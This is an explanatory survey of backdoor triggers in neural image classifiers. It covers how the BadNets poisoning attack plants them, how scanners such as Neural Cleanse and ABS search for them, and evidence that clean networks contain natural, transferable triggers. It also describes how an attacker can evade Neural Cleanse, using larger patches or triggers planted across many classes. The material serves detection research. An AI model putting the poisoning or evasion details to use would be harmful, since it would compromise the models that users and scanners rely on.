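# Natural class-specific features that resemble backdoor triggers in neural networks

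## Backdoors, triggers and how scanners search for them

A neural network with a backdoor works normally except when a particular pattern in the input, called the trigger, makes it give a particular answer. A planted trigger is one that somebody built into the network by tampering with its data, training or weights. A natural trigger works the same way but occurs in a clean network, which is one produced by ordinary training on data nobody tampered with. Scanners, the tools that check finished networks for planted backdoors, can misreport a natural trigger as a planted one.

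Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) point out in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that most of the literature on backdoors deals with classifiers. The early attacks and scanners worked on images.

### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns one score for each class. The scores are usually scaled to add up to 1 so that they can be read as probabilities, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

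Layers of simple units called neurons connect the picture to the scores. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function. The result is its activation. Layer *i* computes $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$, where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned during training. The activations of the middle layers are the network's internal features. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The scores depend on the picture only through the last of these layers, so anything that moves its activations far enough in the right direction makes the network predict the class, even if the object isn't in the picture.

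Training adjusts the weights until a loss, summed over many labelled examples, is small. The loss measures how far the scores are from the labels. It does not specify which features of an image the network should use to predict the label, and an attacker can exploit this.

### The BadNets attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) imagined a user who pays someone else to train a network and then checks its accuracy on their own test images. A dishonest trainer has to pass that check and still keep control of the network. In the first experiment, on handwritten digits, the researchers copied a random share of the training images, added a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies false labels. They then added the copies to the training set and retrained the network.

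Across all 90 pairs of true digit and false digit, the single-pixel attack raised the error rate on ordinary images by at most 0.17 percentage points over that of an honestly trained network, so the user's check would find nothing. On stamped images, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

This works because the total loss is now a sum over the ordinary images plus a sum over the stamped ones, and training adjusts the weights to make both sums small. A stamped copy and its original differ only in the patch but have different labels, so the network learns a strong internal feature for the patch.

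The same method worked on American traffic signs. Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto pictures of stop signs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. The three resulting networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with these triggers as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of one network that were active only when the trigger was present.

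In the digit experiment, the researchers checked that the bottom right corner is dark in every untampered image, so that no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident. Their trigger therefore had nothing to do with any digit, but this was the attacker's choice and backdoors in general don't require it.

### Stamping, success rates and victim classes

A single formula covers patches of any shape. To stamp an image *x*, compute

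$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\delta$$

pixel by pixel. The pattern δ holds the trigger's colours and has the same dimensions as the image. The mask *m* holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original there. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.2 and the pattern has brightness 1.0 at the same spot. With *m* = 1 the stamped pixel is 1.0, with *m* = 0 it stays at 0.2, and with *m* = 0.5 it becomes 0.6. A sticker like the yellow square has a mask of ones where the sticker lies and zeros everywhere else. (Some triggers do not fit the formula. A photo filter that recolours the whole picture changes each image differently and has no fixed pattern.)

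The target class is the class the attacker wants the network to output. The attack success rate is the share of stamped test images that the network assigns to that class. Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class from this calculation. Otherwise, with ten equally common classes, a pattern with no effect would score about 10%, because the network already classifies the target's own images correctly.

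Triggers also differ in which images they work on. Some make the network assign images of any class to the target class. Others work on a single victim class, the true class of the images the attacker wants misread, and may not affect images of other classes. The BadNets experiments mostly used the second kind (stop signs read as speed limits, one digit read as another), and in one variant the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up. Scanners mostly look for triggers that work on every class, because that search takes far less computation. Ten classes give ten possible targets but 90 pairs of victim and target. A face-recognition network with 1,283 people has more than 1.6 million pairs.

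### Trigger inversion and Neural Cleanse

A user with a suspect network does not know whether it has a backdoor, what the trigger would be or which class it would target. Trigger inversion works backwards from a given class, using optimisation to search for a small pattern that makes the network classify many inputs as that class. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, set the standard for these scanners. It needs the network and a set of correctly labelled clean images.

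For each class *t* it minimises

$$\ell\big(t,\, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over the mask and the pattern, across the clean images. The first term measures how far the network's scores *f*(*x'*) for a stamped image are from the answer *t*. The second is the size of the mask, the sum of all its values, so a solid 4 × 4 patch has size 16. The weight λ sets the balance between the two, and the procedure adjusts it along the way so that more than 99% of the images still go to *t*. Because mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, ordinary gradient descent can shrink the mask little by little. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

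Each class's run produces one candidate trigger. Neural Cleanse then compares the sizes of the trigger masks using the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that one or two extreme values barely affect. It finds the median mask size, then each size's distance from that median, then the median of those distances. It multiplies that last median by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. A class's anomaly index is its mask size's distance from the median size, divided by this scaled figure. The scanner flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

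Take ten invented mask sizes, for a ten-class network on images of 32 × 32 pixels:

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 97 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 76 | 9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 14 | 71 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 90 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 112 | 27 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 70 | 15 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 86 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 93 | 8 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 80 | 5 | 0.4 |

The median size is 85 and the median distance from it is 8.5, which becomes 12.6 when multiplied by the constant. Class 3 is 71 below the median, so its index is 71 / 12.6, or 5.6, and the scanner reports it as the target of a backdoor. Class 5 also has an index above 2, but the scanner ignores it because its size is above the median.

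If class 3 had needed a mask of 55 instead of 14, its index would be 30 / 12.6, or about 2.4. The scanner would still flag it, although 55 is not much smaller than the 70 of class 6. The test is relative, so a class can stand out because the other classes' masks happen to be similar in size, even if no attacker is involved.

Wang and colleagues justify the threshold by saying that a value with an index above 2 has more than a 95% chance of being an outlier. That figure applies to one class at a time. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary classes would fall that far below the median, and a ten-class network with no backdoor would have roughly a one in five chance of containing at least one. Real mask sizes are not normally distributed (they cannot be negative, for example), so these figures are only a rough guide to how strict the threshold is.

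In the paper's own tests, the rule separated all six backdoored networks, which had an index above 3, from the matching clean networks, which stayed below 2. The recovered masks were often close in size to the planted triggers, with 14.7 against 16 in a traffic-sign network and 22.8 against 25 in the 1,283-person face network. But two of the networks came from a different attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons. Their planted triggers had sizes of about 3,500, while the search found masks of 311 and 574 that looked different and were in other parts of the image. Inversion therefore finds a small pattern that works, which need not be the one the attacker used.

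The search can also flag classes that nobody attacked. In the backdoored face network, Neural Cleanse correctly flagged the target but also flagged 23 other people. Wang and colleagues did not think this was much of a problem, because those classes were easier to reach than the rest and a user might want to know that.

An attacker can evade this kind of test. In the traffic-sign network, planted squares larger than 14 × 14 pixels had recovered masks as large as those of classes without a backdoor. Planting separate triggers for more than 8 of the 43 classes also made detection harder, because small masks were no longer unusual.

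### Artificial Brain Stimulation

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduces Artificial Brain Stimulation, a scanner that tests individual neurons for signs of a backdoor. It runs an ordinary image through the network, varies one neuron's activation over a range of values while holding the rest of its layer fixed, and records the class scores. A neuron becomes a candidate if some range of values raises the score of one particular class well above the others on images of every other class. For each of the ten strongest candidates, the scanner then runs a trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that excites the neuron while disturbing its neighbours as little as possible, within a limit on mask size. If the recovered pattern sends nearly all the test images to one class, the scanner treats the network as backdoored. The method can work with one image per class and can also detect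 triggers that are simple photo filters. It assumes that a single neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor and that the trigger works on nearly any image, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might break either assumption.

### The inference behind the scanners

Neural Cleanse compares mask sizes, while ABS caps the mask size and compares success rates. Both flag a small pattern that sends every input to one class as probably planted.

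The argument for this has two steps, and they are not equally secure. Write $s_t$ for the size of the smallest mask that sends everything to class *t*, and |*T*| for the size of a planted trigger aimed at *t*. Then

$$s_t \le |T| \ll s_i \quad \text{for every other class } i.$$

The left half is nearly true by definition. If the planted trigger works on every image, it is one of the masks that work, so the smallest such mask cannot be larger. The right half depends on what ordinary training does to the other classes, so it isn't guaranteed. Wang and colleagues support it with a geometrical picture in which each class occupies its own region of the space of possible images. Moving everything from the other regions into one of them takes a large change, but a backdoor opens a shortcut. Liu and colleagues similarly picture an ordinary class as a local hill and a backdoor as a ridge that runs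 across the whole landscape. These intuitions are reasonable and broadly fit the experiments, but the experiments cover a limited number of networks and attacks.

Without the right half, a scanner can still find small patterns but has no grounds for calling them planted. Gu and colleagues had distinguished their attack from universal perturbations, single small changes that make a network misclassify most inputs, because those are bugs in networks nobody attacked. This distinction depends on the network's history, which a scanner can't check because it has only the finished weights and a few images.

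In the ABS experiments, the scanner had already found trigger-like patterns in some clean networks, which had no planted backdoor. These networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the patterns made them classify up to 80% of the test images as "deer". The patterns looked like antlers. Most of the deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so ordinary training could have taught the networks to associate the two. It remained unclear whether the deer class was an oddity of one small dataset or whether ordinary training regularly produces patterns that behave like triggers.

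## What a natural trigger is, and the search for them in clean networks

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and anyone can download clean networks trained on it. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found that pasting a certain patch of 25 × 25 pixels into the top left corner of hummingbird photographs made one of these networks classify 78% of them as juncos, which are small sparrows. Up close, the patch looks like a junco's eye and beak. It covers about 1.2% of an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks.

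Like a planted trigger, the patch is one fixed pattern that fits the stamping formula and works on most images of its victim class, while a person still sees a hummingbird with something odd in the corner. It also resembles the antler patterns that ABS found for the deer class in CIFAR-10, which makes it less likely that those were a quirk of one small dataset. Liu and colleagues attribute the junco patch to the similarity of the two birds and suggest that any network that tells them apart may have such a trigger. One example doesn't show how common these patterns are, and counting them requires a definition.

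### A definition that leaves out history

*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a trigger in a way that covers both planted and natural ones. "Inherent backdoor" is the paper's term for what a natural trigger activates. The paper treats a trigger as a function *g* that takes an input and returns an altered one, and that must have four properties.

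The first is functionality, which means that the network *f* is accurate on ordinary inputs. Its average loss over inputs *x* with true labels *y* has to stay below a small threshold η:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, f(x))\big] \le \eta$$

A network that answers "junco" to everything fails here, so it has no backdoor in this sense, only a bad classifier. The next two properties are exploitability (altered inputs go to the target class *t*) and uniformity (the same *g* works on most inputs of the victim class *v*). One inequality covers both:

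$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in v}\big[\ell(t, f(g(x)))\big] \le \tau$$

For a trigger meant to work on every class, the average runs over all inputs instead of those in *v*. The last property is stability of human perception. If $f_h$ stands for the label a person would give, then altering the input should hardly ever change that label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_h(x), f_h(g(x)))\big] \le \gamma$$

The trigger can be visible. For example, a yellow Post-it on a stop sign is easy to see but doesn't change what the sign is.

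Nobody can compute $f_h$, so Tao and colleagues replace the last condition with a limit on distance:

$$\Phi\big(h(g(x)), h(x)\big) \le \beta$$

Here *h* converts each image into a form suited to the comparison, Φ measures the distance between the two results, and β is the limit on that distance. For a patch, *h* leaves the image unchanged and Φ counts the changed pixels. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture changes every pixel, so Φ instead measures the largest change to any one pixel. A photo filter changes every pixel by a lot, so *h* is a separate network that summarises the image's features, and Φ compares the two summaries.

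None of these conditions depends on how the network was trained. If an honest trainer and a dishonest one happened to arrive at identical weights, either both networks would meet the definition or neither would, even though only one contains a planted trigger. Tao and colleagues compare this to ordinary software, where a programmer can plant a security hole or create one by mistake, and the hole is equally exploitable either way. In their account, planted and natural backdoors differ only in how they arose.

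The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US government research programme on backdoor detection, identifies the same two consequences of what it calls natural vulnerabilities. An adversary could exploit a clean network by inserting the right triggers, and a detector could mistake the clean network for a tampered one.

Whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally still matters to the attacker. Planting one requires access to the training process, or at least to the weights, but lets the attacker choose the pattern. Tao and colleagues assume that someone exploiting a natural trigger has only a copy of the trained network and a small number of inputs. That access is much easier to get, but the attacker is limited to patterns the network already responds to.

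### Adversarial and universal perturbations

Clean networks have other well-known weaknesses, some of which closely resemble natural triggers. The most familiar is the adversarial example, an image with a small change computed for that image alone to make a network misclassify it. Tao and colleagues say that triggers differ from these attacks in their uniformity, meaning that the same trigger works on many images.

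Taken literally, the definition doesn't quite do this, because it allows *g* to be any function from inputs to inputs, including "run the attack algorithm on this image". In practice, the restriction comes from how the search is done. Tao and colleagues fit the parameters of *g* on one set of images, freeze them and then test *g* on others, so the trigger cannot be optimized against the network again for each image. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, comes closer to stating this restriction when it informally describes a trigger as "some fixed input transformation".

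Some experimental evidence also supports distinguishing natural triggers from adversarial examples. Developers can train a network to resist adversarial examples by showing it such examples during training. Tao and colleagues tested five ImageNet networks trained this way, and at the weaker settings they still found patch triggers with success rates above 70%. A network that resists small changes made for one image can therefore still be vulnerable to a conspicuous patch.

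Universal perturbations are more like natural triggers, because one change works on most images. Tao and colleagues point to three differences. A standard universal perturbation causes errors without targeting a particular class, acts only on raw inputs such as pixels, and may change each pixel only slightly. A natural trigger has a target class and can be a bright patch or a photo filter.

These are differences of scope. A universal perturbation aimed at a single class would meet every condition of the definition. The study's list of triggers also includes faint patterns spread across the whole image that are hard to tell apart from universal perturbations.

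*Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of networks that process program code, defines natural backdoors differently. It reserves the term for triggers that originate in features of the training data, which the network has learned through biased or spurious correlations. The junco patch seems to qualify, since it looks like part of a junco. Other cases are harder to classify. Tao and colleagues also searched for a trigger that alters an image's spatial frequencies, meaning how quickly its brightness varies from one pixel to the next. Across 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, they found triggers that sent an average of 89.40% of all images to one chosen class. In the example they show, the altered image looks as if it had raindrops or ripples on it. People can't tell by looking whether such a pattern comes from the training photographs, so applying a definition based on origin requires further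 experiments, such as comparing networks trained on the same data. Tao and colleagues' definition can be checked on a single trained network, but it groups together patterns that may have quite different causes.

### Natural objects as planted triggers

The phrase "natural backdoor" also has a meaning largely unrelated to clean networks. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (2022), wanted to study backdoors whose triggers are everyday objects. Such a study needs photographs of the trigger object next to members of many classes, and an earlier collection of about 3,000 had taken months to make. So they looked for objects that already appear together in ImageNet and in Open Images, a dataset whose labels list all the objects in each picture.

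Wenger and colleagues drew a graph with a node for each kind of object and a link between any two that appear in the same picture, weighted by the number of pictures they share. An object with many strong links can serve as a trigger. The classes to attack come from those it links to, after an algorithm removes classes that overlap too much with one another. In Open Images, for example, jeans appear in pictures of guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and horses. Wenger and colleagues then falsely labeled the pictures containing the trigger object as the target class and trained networks on the mixture. They call such a collection a natural backdoor dataset.

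The trigger depends on the false labels. On Open Images, networks trained with them assigned 68% of the pictures containing the trigger object to the target class, while networks trained without them assigned 0%. With the false labels, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79% to 72%. Jeans appearing next to guitars in the training pictures did not by itself create a trigger that an attacker could use in this way. By the test of history, these are therefore planted triggers, even though they are natural objects. Scanners also have trouble with them, and Neural Cleanse identified the right target class in only 16% of the backdoored networks.

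### The search through 40 image networks

To find out how common natural triggers are, Tao and colleagues downloaded 40 clean image classifiers with 34 different designs. They drew 20 at random from the 36 ImageNet networks on the official website of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and another 20 from the 32 CIFAR-10 networks in two popular public repositories. They also added 14 text classifiers, which need separate treatment because they work differently.

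They did not know in advance what natural triggers would look like, so they used published attacks as a guide. For each of 11 ways of planting a trigger in an image classifier, they asked whether a clean network already responds to a trigger of the same form. Two templates cover all 11. The first is the stamping formula with one extension:

$$g_\theta(x) = \big(1-m_{\theta_1}(x)\big)\cdot x + m_{\theta_1}(x)\cdot\delta_{\theta_2}(x)$$

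The mask and the pattern can now depend on the image, so a trigger may appear in a different place on each picture as long as one fixed function decides where. If both are constants, this is an ordinary patch. The second template handles changes that affect the whole picture, such as filters:

$$g_\theta(x) = \text{Decoder}\big(\text{conv}_\theta(\text{Encoder}(x))\big)$$

An existing encoder turns the image into features, a single adjustable layer recombines them, and a decoder turns the result back into an image.

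The search then adjusts the parameters θ by gradient descent, leaving the network under test unchanged, to make the following as small as possible on average:

$$\ell\big(t, f(g_\theta(x))\big) + \lambda k\left[\frac{\Phi\big(h(g_\theta(x)), h(x)\big)}{\beta}\right]^{b}$$

The first term rewards triggers that produce the target class. The second penalizes distance, and because the exponent *b* is greater than 1, the penalty stays small well inside the limit β and rises steeply beyond it. With *b* = 10, for example, the penalty is 0.001 λ*k* at half the limit, λ*k* at the limit, and about 58 λ*k* at one and a half times the limit. Unlike Neural Cleanse, this search puts almost no pressure on a trigger to shrink once it is well inside the limit.

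For most trigger types, Tao and colleagues used only 300 images to find a trigger in an ImageNet network and 100 images to find one in a CIFAR-10 network. Triggers that adapt to each image needed 2,000 and 5,000 images, respectively. They measured success on the whole test set, so the high success rates are not the result of fitting a few images.

The next table gives their results for the CIFAR-10 networks, with triggers meant to work on images of every class.

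| Trigger type | What it does to the image | Average success | Range across the 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Puts a fixed patch in a fixed place | 88.31% | 75.89–95.54% |
| Dynamic | Adds a patch whose pattern and place depend on the image | 83.58% | 59.10–97.96% |
| Input-aware | Changes a limited number of pixels, in a shape that depends on the image | 57.73% | 37.46–82.08% |
| Composite | Replaces half of the image | 99.95% | 99.86–100.00% |
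| WaNet | Warps the image slightly, which twists lines | 31.50% | 18.90–46.38% |
| Invisible | Adds faint noise everywhere | 95.53% | 73.45–99.60% |
| Blend | Mixes in a second picture or random pattern | 86.39% | 61.34–99.91% |
| Reflection | Adds a picture as if reflected in glass | 79.72% | 60.47–91.89% |
| SIG | Adds faint stripes | 68.65% | 39.32–86.31% |
| Filter | Recolours the picture like a photo app | 67.99% | 29.51–94.41% |
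| DFST | Restyles the picture, for example as if at sunrise | 89.78% | 74.12–98.08% |

Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes for each network and trigger type, and these averages include only the highest success rate from each set, so a class picked at random would probably do worse. They also included the target's own images in the calculation, which raises the figures a little. Even so, every one of the 20 networks had a patch that sent at least three quarters of all images to one class, which is a strong effect. Among the ImageNet networks, nearly all the patch triggers of this kind succeeded on more than 80% of images.

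WaNet is the only trigger type for which the search clearly failed. Tao and colleagues conclude that clean networks have no natural triggers of this type. They suggest that this is because such twisted lines do not occur in real photographs, so the networks never learned to use them, but they did not test this explanation. A poor search method could produce the same low figure, although they report that the search could recover effective triggers from networks with planted ones.

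In VGG16, a standard ImageNet network, a natural trigger of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, made the network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one of its 1,000 classes. For comparison, Tao and colleagues show a patch that an earlier study had planted in another ImageNet network. That patch measured about 48 × 48 pixels, or 4.6% of the image, roughly five times the area of the natural trigger. Another network, DenseNet-161, had a trigger whose position varies from image to image and which makes the network classify every test image of a cat as a bird.

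The VGG16 patch is evidence against the second step of the scanners' argument, that a class nobody attacked needs a far larger mask than any planted trigger. However, the two patches come from different networks, which matters more for some scanners than for others. If VGG16 had equally small patches for all 1,000 classes, Neural Cleanse would flag none of them because none would be an outlier. ABS could still flag them because its limit on mask size is fixed.

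Tao and colleagues found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in each of the 54 networks. They also ran three existing scanners on the same networks. Neural Cleanse found 24 triggers, ABS found 53, and Pixel, a newer trigger-inversion method by some of the same researchers, found 65. Most of this gap is probably due to the types of trigger each tool looks for. The three scanners found only patches, while the 315 include filters, stripes, reflections and other types. We can therefore infer little from the comparison about how well the scanners search for patches.

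### Cases where a person's answer might change

The condition on human perception is what makes a trigger a fault in the network, and some reported triggers do not clearly meet it. Liu and colleagues give an extreme example. If 80% of an image is replaced with part of a picture of class *T*, the network will very likely classify the image as *T*, and they are willing to call the replaced area a natural trigger. It does not qualify under the definition of Tao and colleagues. The network is accurate, the altered images are classified as *T* and the same replacement works on any image, but a person would also answer *T*, so the network has made no mistake. Liu and colleagues use the term more broadly for a practical reason, which is that a scanner that allows very large masks will find patterns like this. As a definition, however, the broader usage would give every competent classifier a natural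 trigger for every class.

The composite trigger is a harder case because it replaces half of the image. In the original planted version, an attacker combines two classes and labels the result as a third. For example, the network classifies an image that is half aeroplane and half car as "cat". A person sees an aeroplane and a car but no cat, so the attack clearly exploits a fault in the network, however much of the image it covers.

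The natural version lacks that safeguard. It searches for any half-image that produces the target class, and its formula allows the half-image to depict the target class itself. In Tao and colleagues' example, the pasted half resembles part of an aeroplane. If the target is "aeroplane", the network's output is one of two defensible answers for a picture that contains two things. The definition assumes that a person would give a single answer, which is doubtful for such a picture. Tao and colleagues call the 99.95% success rate "not surprising", because replacing half of an image with another class is very likely to change the result. This is a good reason to exclude the composite figures when judging how faulty clean networks are.

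Small changes can fail the condition too. EX-RAY describes a clean network, from the TrojAI programme's scanning competition, that classifies invented traffic signs. Two of its classes are blue octagons that differ only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS found a pattern resembling the target's symbol and reported the network as backdoored. Pasting one symbol exactly over the other changes only a few pixels, which would satisfy any reasonable limit, but it produces a genuine sign of the other class, and a person who knows the signs would recognise it as one.

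Distance is therefore an imperfect substitute for perception. Counting changed pixels allows the swapped symbol, which changes what the sign is, and would exclude a photo filter that changes every pixel of a cat picture, even though the picture still shows a cat. Measuring filters by their features instead deals with the second problem but not the first. The junco patch qualifies both by distance and by perception, since it is small and sits in a corner, where it leaves the hummingbird intact.

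### How far the count of 315 depends on the limits

Tao and colleagues accept a natural trigger only if it is no larger than the corresponding planted one. This rule is fair for testing whether attackers still need to plant anything, but its size limits come from the designs of earlier attacks, not from measurements of what people notice. In the study, a planted dynamic trigger covers 6% of the image and a planted composite trigger covers 50%, so natural triggers of each type can cover up to the same share.

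Liu and colleagues show that the limit on mask size can greatly affect how many clean networks appear to have a backdoor. In the second round of the TrojAI competition, the planted patches (coloured polygons) ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. The team ran ABS on the round's 552 clean networks and raised its maximum mask size from 400 pixels to 3,200. The number of these networks in which ABS reported a backdoor rose steeply, to more than 400.

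The limits can also lower the count. In Tao and colleagues' test, the ImageNet network with the strongest adversarial training had a patch trigger, but they treated it as invalid because it was much larger than the limit.

The loss threshold is also a choice, because the definition requires the trigger's loss to be "small" without giving a number. In the CIFAR-10 results, Tao and colleagues treat an average success of 31.50% as no trigger and one of 57.73% as reasonable. They also tried very few classes. An ImageNet network has 1,000 possible targets and 999,000 pairs of victim and target, but they tested only five or six targets and three to five pairs for each network, so a fuller search would almost certainly find more triggers. The total of 315 is also puzzling, because the 2022 preprint gives the same number for 56 networks. The two extra networks process program code, and the preprint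 reports natural triggers in those too, so removing them should have changed the total.

For these reasons, 315 is a poor measure of how many natural triggers clean networks contain. The claim that each network has at least one is much less sensitive to the limits, at least for images. It holds without the composite triggers, because every CIFAR-10 network also had a patch that worked on at least 75% of images. Some of the patches would also meet a far stricter limit. The one in VGG16 would still count if ImageNet patches were limited to 1% of the image.

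## Whether the patterns belong to the class or to one network

Tao and colleagues found at least one natural trigger in every clean network they searched, but they mostly searched each network on its own, so their count doesn't show whether different networks share the same triggers. A pattern that works because of how deer or juncos look in the training photographs should work on any network trained on those photographs. If it works because of an accident in one network's weights, it should fail on other networks, and retraining that network might remove it.

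### Three tests of stability

The weights of a trained network depend on its training data, its architecture (the kind, number and arrangement of its layers), and training settings such as the learning rate. They also depend on chance, because training starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order. To find out whether a trigger is stable, researchers can test the same trigger on other networks trained on the same data, on the same network retrained with other settings, and on networks with a different architecture.

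A class-specific trigger passes all three tests, because its effect comes from how members of the class look. A network-specific trigger works only on the network that produced it. In a middle case, the trigger comes from a coincidence in the training photographs. If most photographs of one class happen to have a blue background, every network trained on them might respond to blue patches, although blue has little to do with the class. Telling such a trigger from a class-specific one would require networks trained on separately collected photographs of the same classes, and Tao and colleagues did not run that test.

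The strength of a given type of trigger can vary between similar networks. The 20 CIFAR-10 networks in the study included two separately trained versions of VGG11, a standard design. Separate searches on the two versions found patch triggers of nearly equal strength, with success rates of 94.39% and 95.54%. The best photo filter found for one version worked on 94.41% of images, while the best found for the other worked on only 29.51%. This is a single pair, and the search may have failed on the second network, but the difference is a reason not to assume that findings about patches also apply to filters.

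### Networks trained on the same photographs

Tao and colleagues took eight clean CIFAR-10 networks from one public repository. Using 100 images, they searched for triggers that worked on three of the networks at once (VGG13, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet), then tried them on the other five. Of the four triggers, two changed a limited number of pixels and two altered the features of the whole picture, as a photo filter does. Within each pair, one trigger was meant for images of every class and the other for a single victim class. The target was class 3 and the victim was class 5, which are cats and dogs in CIFAR-10's standard numbering.

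Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time on networks that were not used to find them. The weakest, which covered the whole picture and was meant for images of every class, made ResNet-34, DenseNet-169 and Inception-v3 classify about half of the test images as the target class, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Clean networks can therefore share triggers. However, searching on three networks at once rejects patterns that work on only one of them, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often a trigger found on a single network would work on others. Dogs and cats are also an easy pair, since they look alike in 32 × 32 pixel photographs.

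A second experiment avoids the first of these problems. Tao and colleagues trained three networks, each on a random 80% of the training images, and searched each network for a patch-type trigger, using the same victim and target classes. Each row of the table below shows how well one network's trigger worked on all three.

| Trigger found on | Success on network 0 | Success on network 1 | Success on network 2 |
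|---|---|---|---|
| Network 0 | 95.20% | 93.20% | 96.30% |
| Network 1 | 85.90% | 91.80% | 91.50% |
| Network 2 | 81.60% | 80.90% | 93.10% |

On average, a trigger worked on 93.4% of images in its own network and 88.2% in the others. Network 0's trigger did slightly better on network 2 than on network 0. A trigger that arose from an accident in one network's weights would not transfer this well, so the result is good evidence that not all natural triggers are network-specific.

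It is weaker evidence that the triggers are class-specific, because any two networks shared, on average, four fifths of their training images. All three triggers consisted mainly of blue pixels, which are not a recognisable part of any object. Tao and colleagues suspect that the networks learn, or overfit to, the same low-level spurious features of the dataset. If so, these triggers belong to the middle case, in which networks respond alike to a feature of the photographs that does not define the class.

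### Retraining with other settings

For the retraining test, Tao and colleagues used ResNet-18, one of the three networks used to generate the shared triggers. They retrained it from scratch 12 times, changing one setting at a time and trying two alternatives for each of six settings. The settings were the batch size (how many images the network processes before each update of its weights), the number of passes through the data, the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the optimiser, and the schedule for changing the learning rate. Every retrained network's accuracy was within 2% of the original's.

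Reducing the batch size from 256 to 128 or 64 had the broadest effect, weakening all four triggers by around 20 points, although they still worked on roughly half of the images or more. Switching the optimiser to Adam noticeably weakened the pixel trigger meant for every class, and changing the schedule affected the whole-picture trigger meant for every class. The number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay made little difference.

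Tao and colleagues suggest that a different batch size or optimiser leads the network to rely on different low-level features, but they did not check this. They also did not retrain the network with its original settings, which would have measured the effect of chance alone. That effect is probably small, because the triggers still worked on networks trained from scratch with a different learning rate or weight decay.

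The triggers therefore still work after retraining, with some losses. But these triggers had already worked on three different networks, and a trigger fitted to ResNet-18 alone might have done worse.

### Other architectures

Networks in the same architecture family share an overall plan but differ in details such as the number of layers. Tao and colleagues built triggers on two networks from one family and tested them on the other networks, doing this for ResNet, VGG and DenseNet. The ResNet triggers, built on the 18-layer and 50-layer versions, worked reasonably well on the 34-layer one. They did worse on the two smallest VGG networks, but the two pixel triggers remained strong on a larger VGG and on a DenseNet. The VGG triggers all had high success rates on VGG networks and, except for the pixel trigger aimed at a single victim class, much lower rates elsewhere. The DenseNet triggers followed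 the same pattern.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the problem lies more in the dataset than in the architecture. This seems right for the exceptional trigger, which worked on nearly every network, but the results for the other triggers partly suggest otherwise. All these networks learned from the same photographs, so if the data alone determined which triggers exist, the architecture family would not matter. A more cautious reading is that the photographs contain many usable features and the architecture influences which ones a network depends on.

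*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a similar pattern for a different kind of attack, in which one network learns to perturb images so that another misclassifies them. Perturbations learned against one ResNet worked much better on other ResNets than on other architectures. The study infers that the perturbations exploit weaknesses shared mainly within an architecture family, not only the weights of one network.

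The ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families are all convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the picture and combine the results layer by layer. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into squares and, in every layer, updates each square's features using those of all the others. Tao and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, searched for triggers on it and on ResNet-50, and then tested each network's triggers on the other.

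Triggers from ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer, whereas some of the transformer's triggers worked on ResNet-50. For the change from class 5 to class 3 (dog to cat), the transformer's trigger succeeded on 80.40% of images in the transformer and 72.40% in ResNet-50. Tao and colleagues found that the transformer's trigger for this change contained features of the target class, while ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. They think this is why only the transformer's trigger worked on the other network.

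### Class-like and noise-like triggers

This comparison suggests a distinction between class-like triggers, in which a person can recognise something of the target class, and noise-like triggers, in which a person cannot. The antlers that ABS found for the deer class and the junco's eye and beak are class-like, while ResNet-50's random pixels are noise-like. The distinction concerns only appearance, so whether class-like triggers are also the ones that carry over has to be tested. The blue patches carried over well even though they don't look like any object.

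The transformer result supports a link between the two, but the experiment was small. The success rates cover one pair of similar classes and one network of each kind, and appearance was judged by eye.

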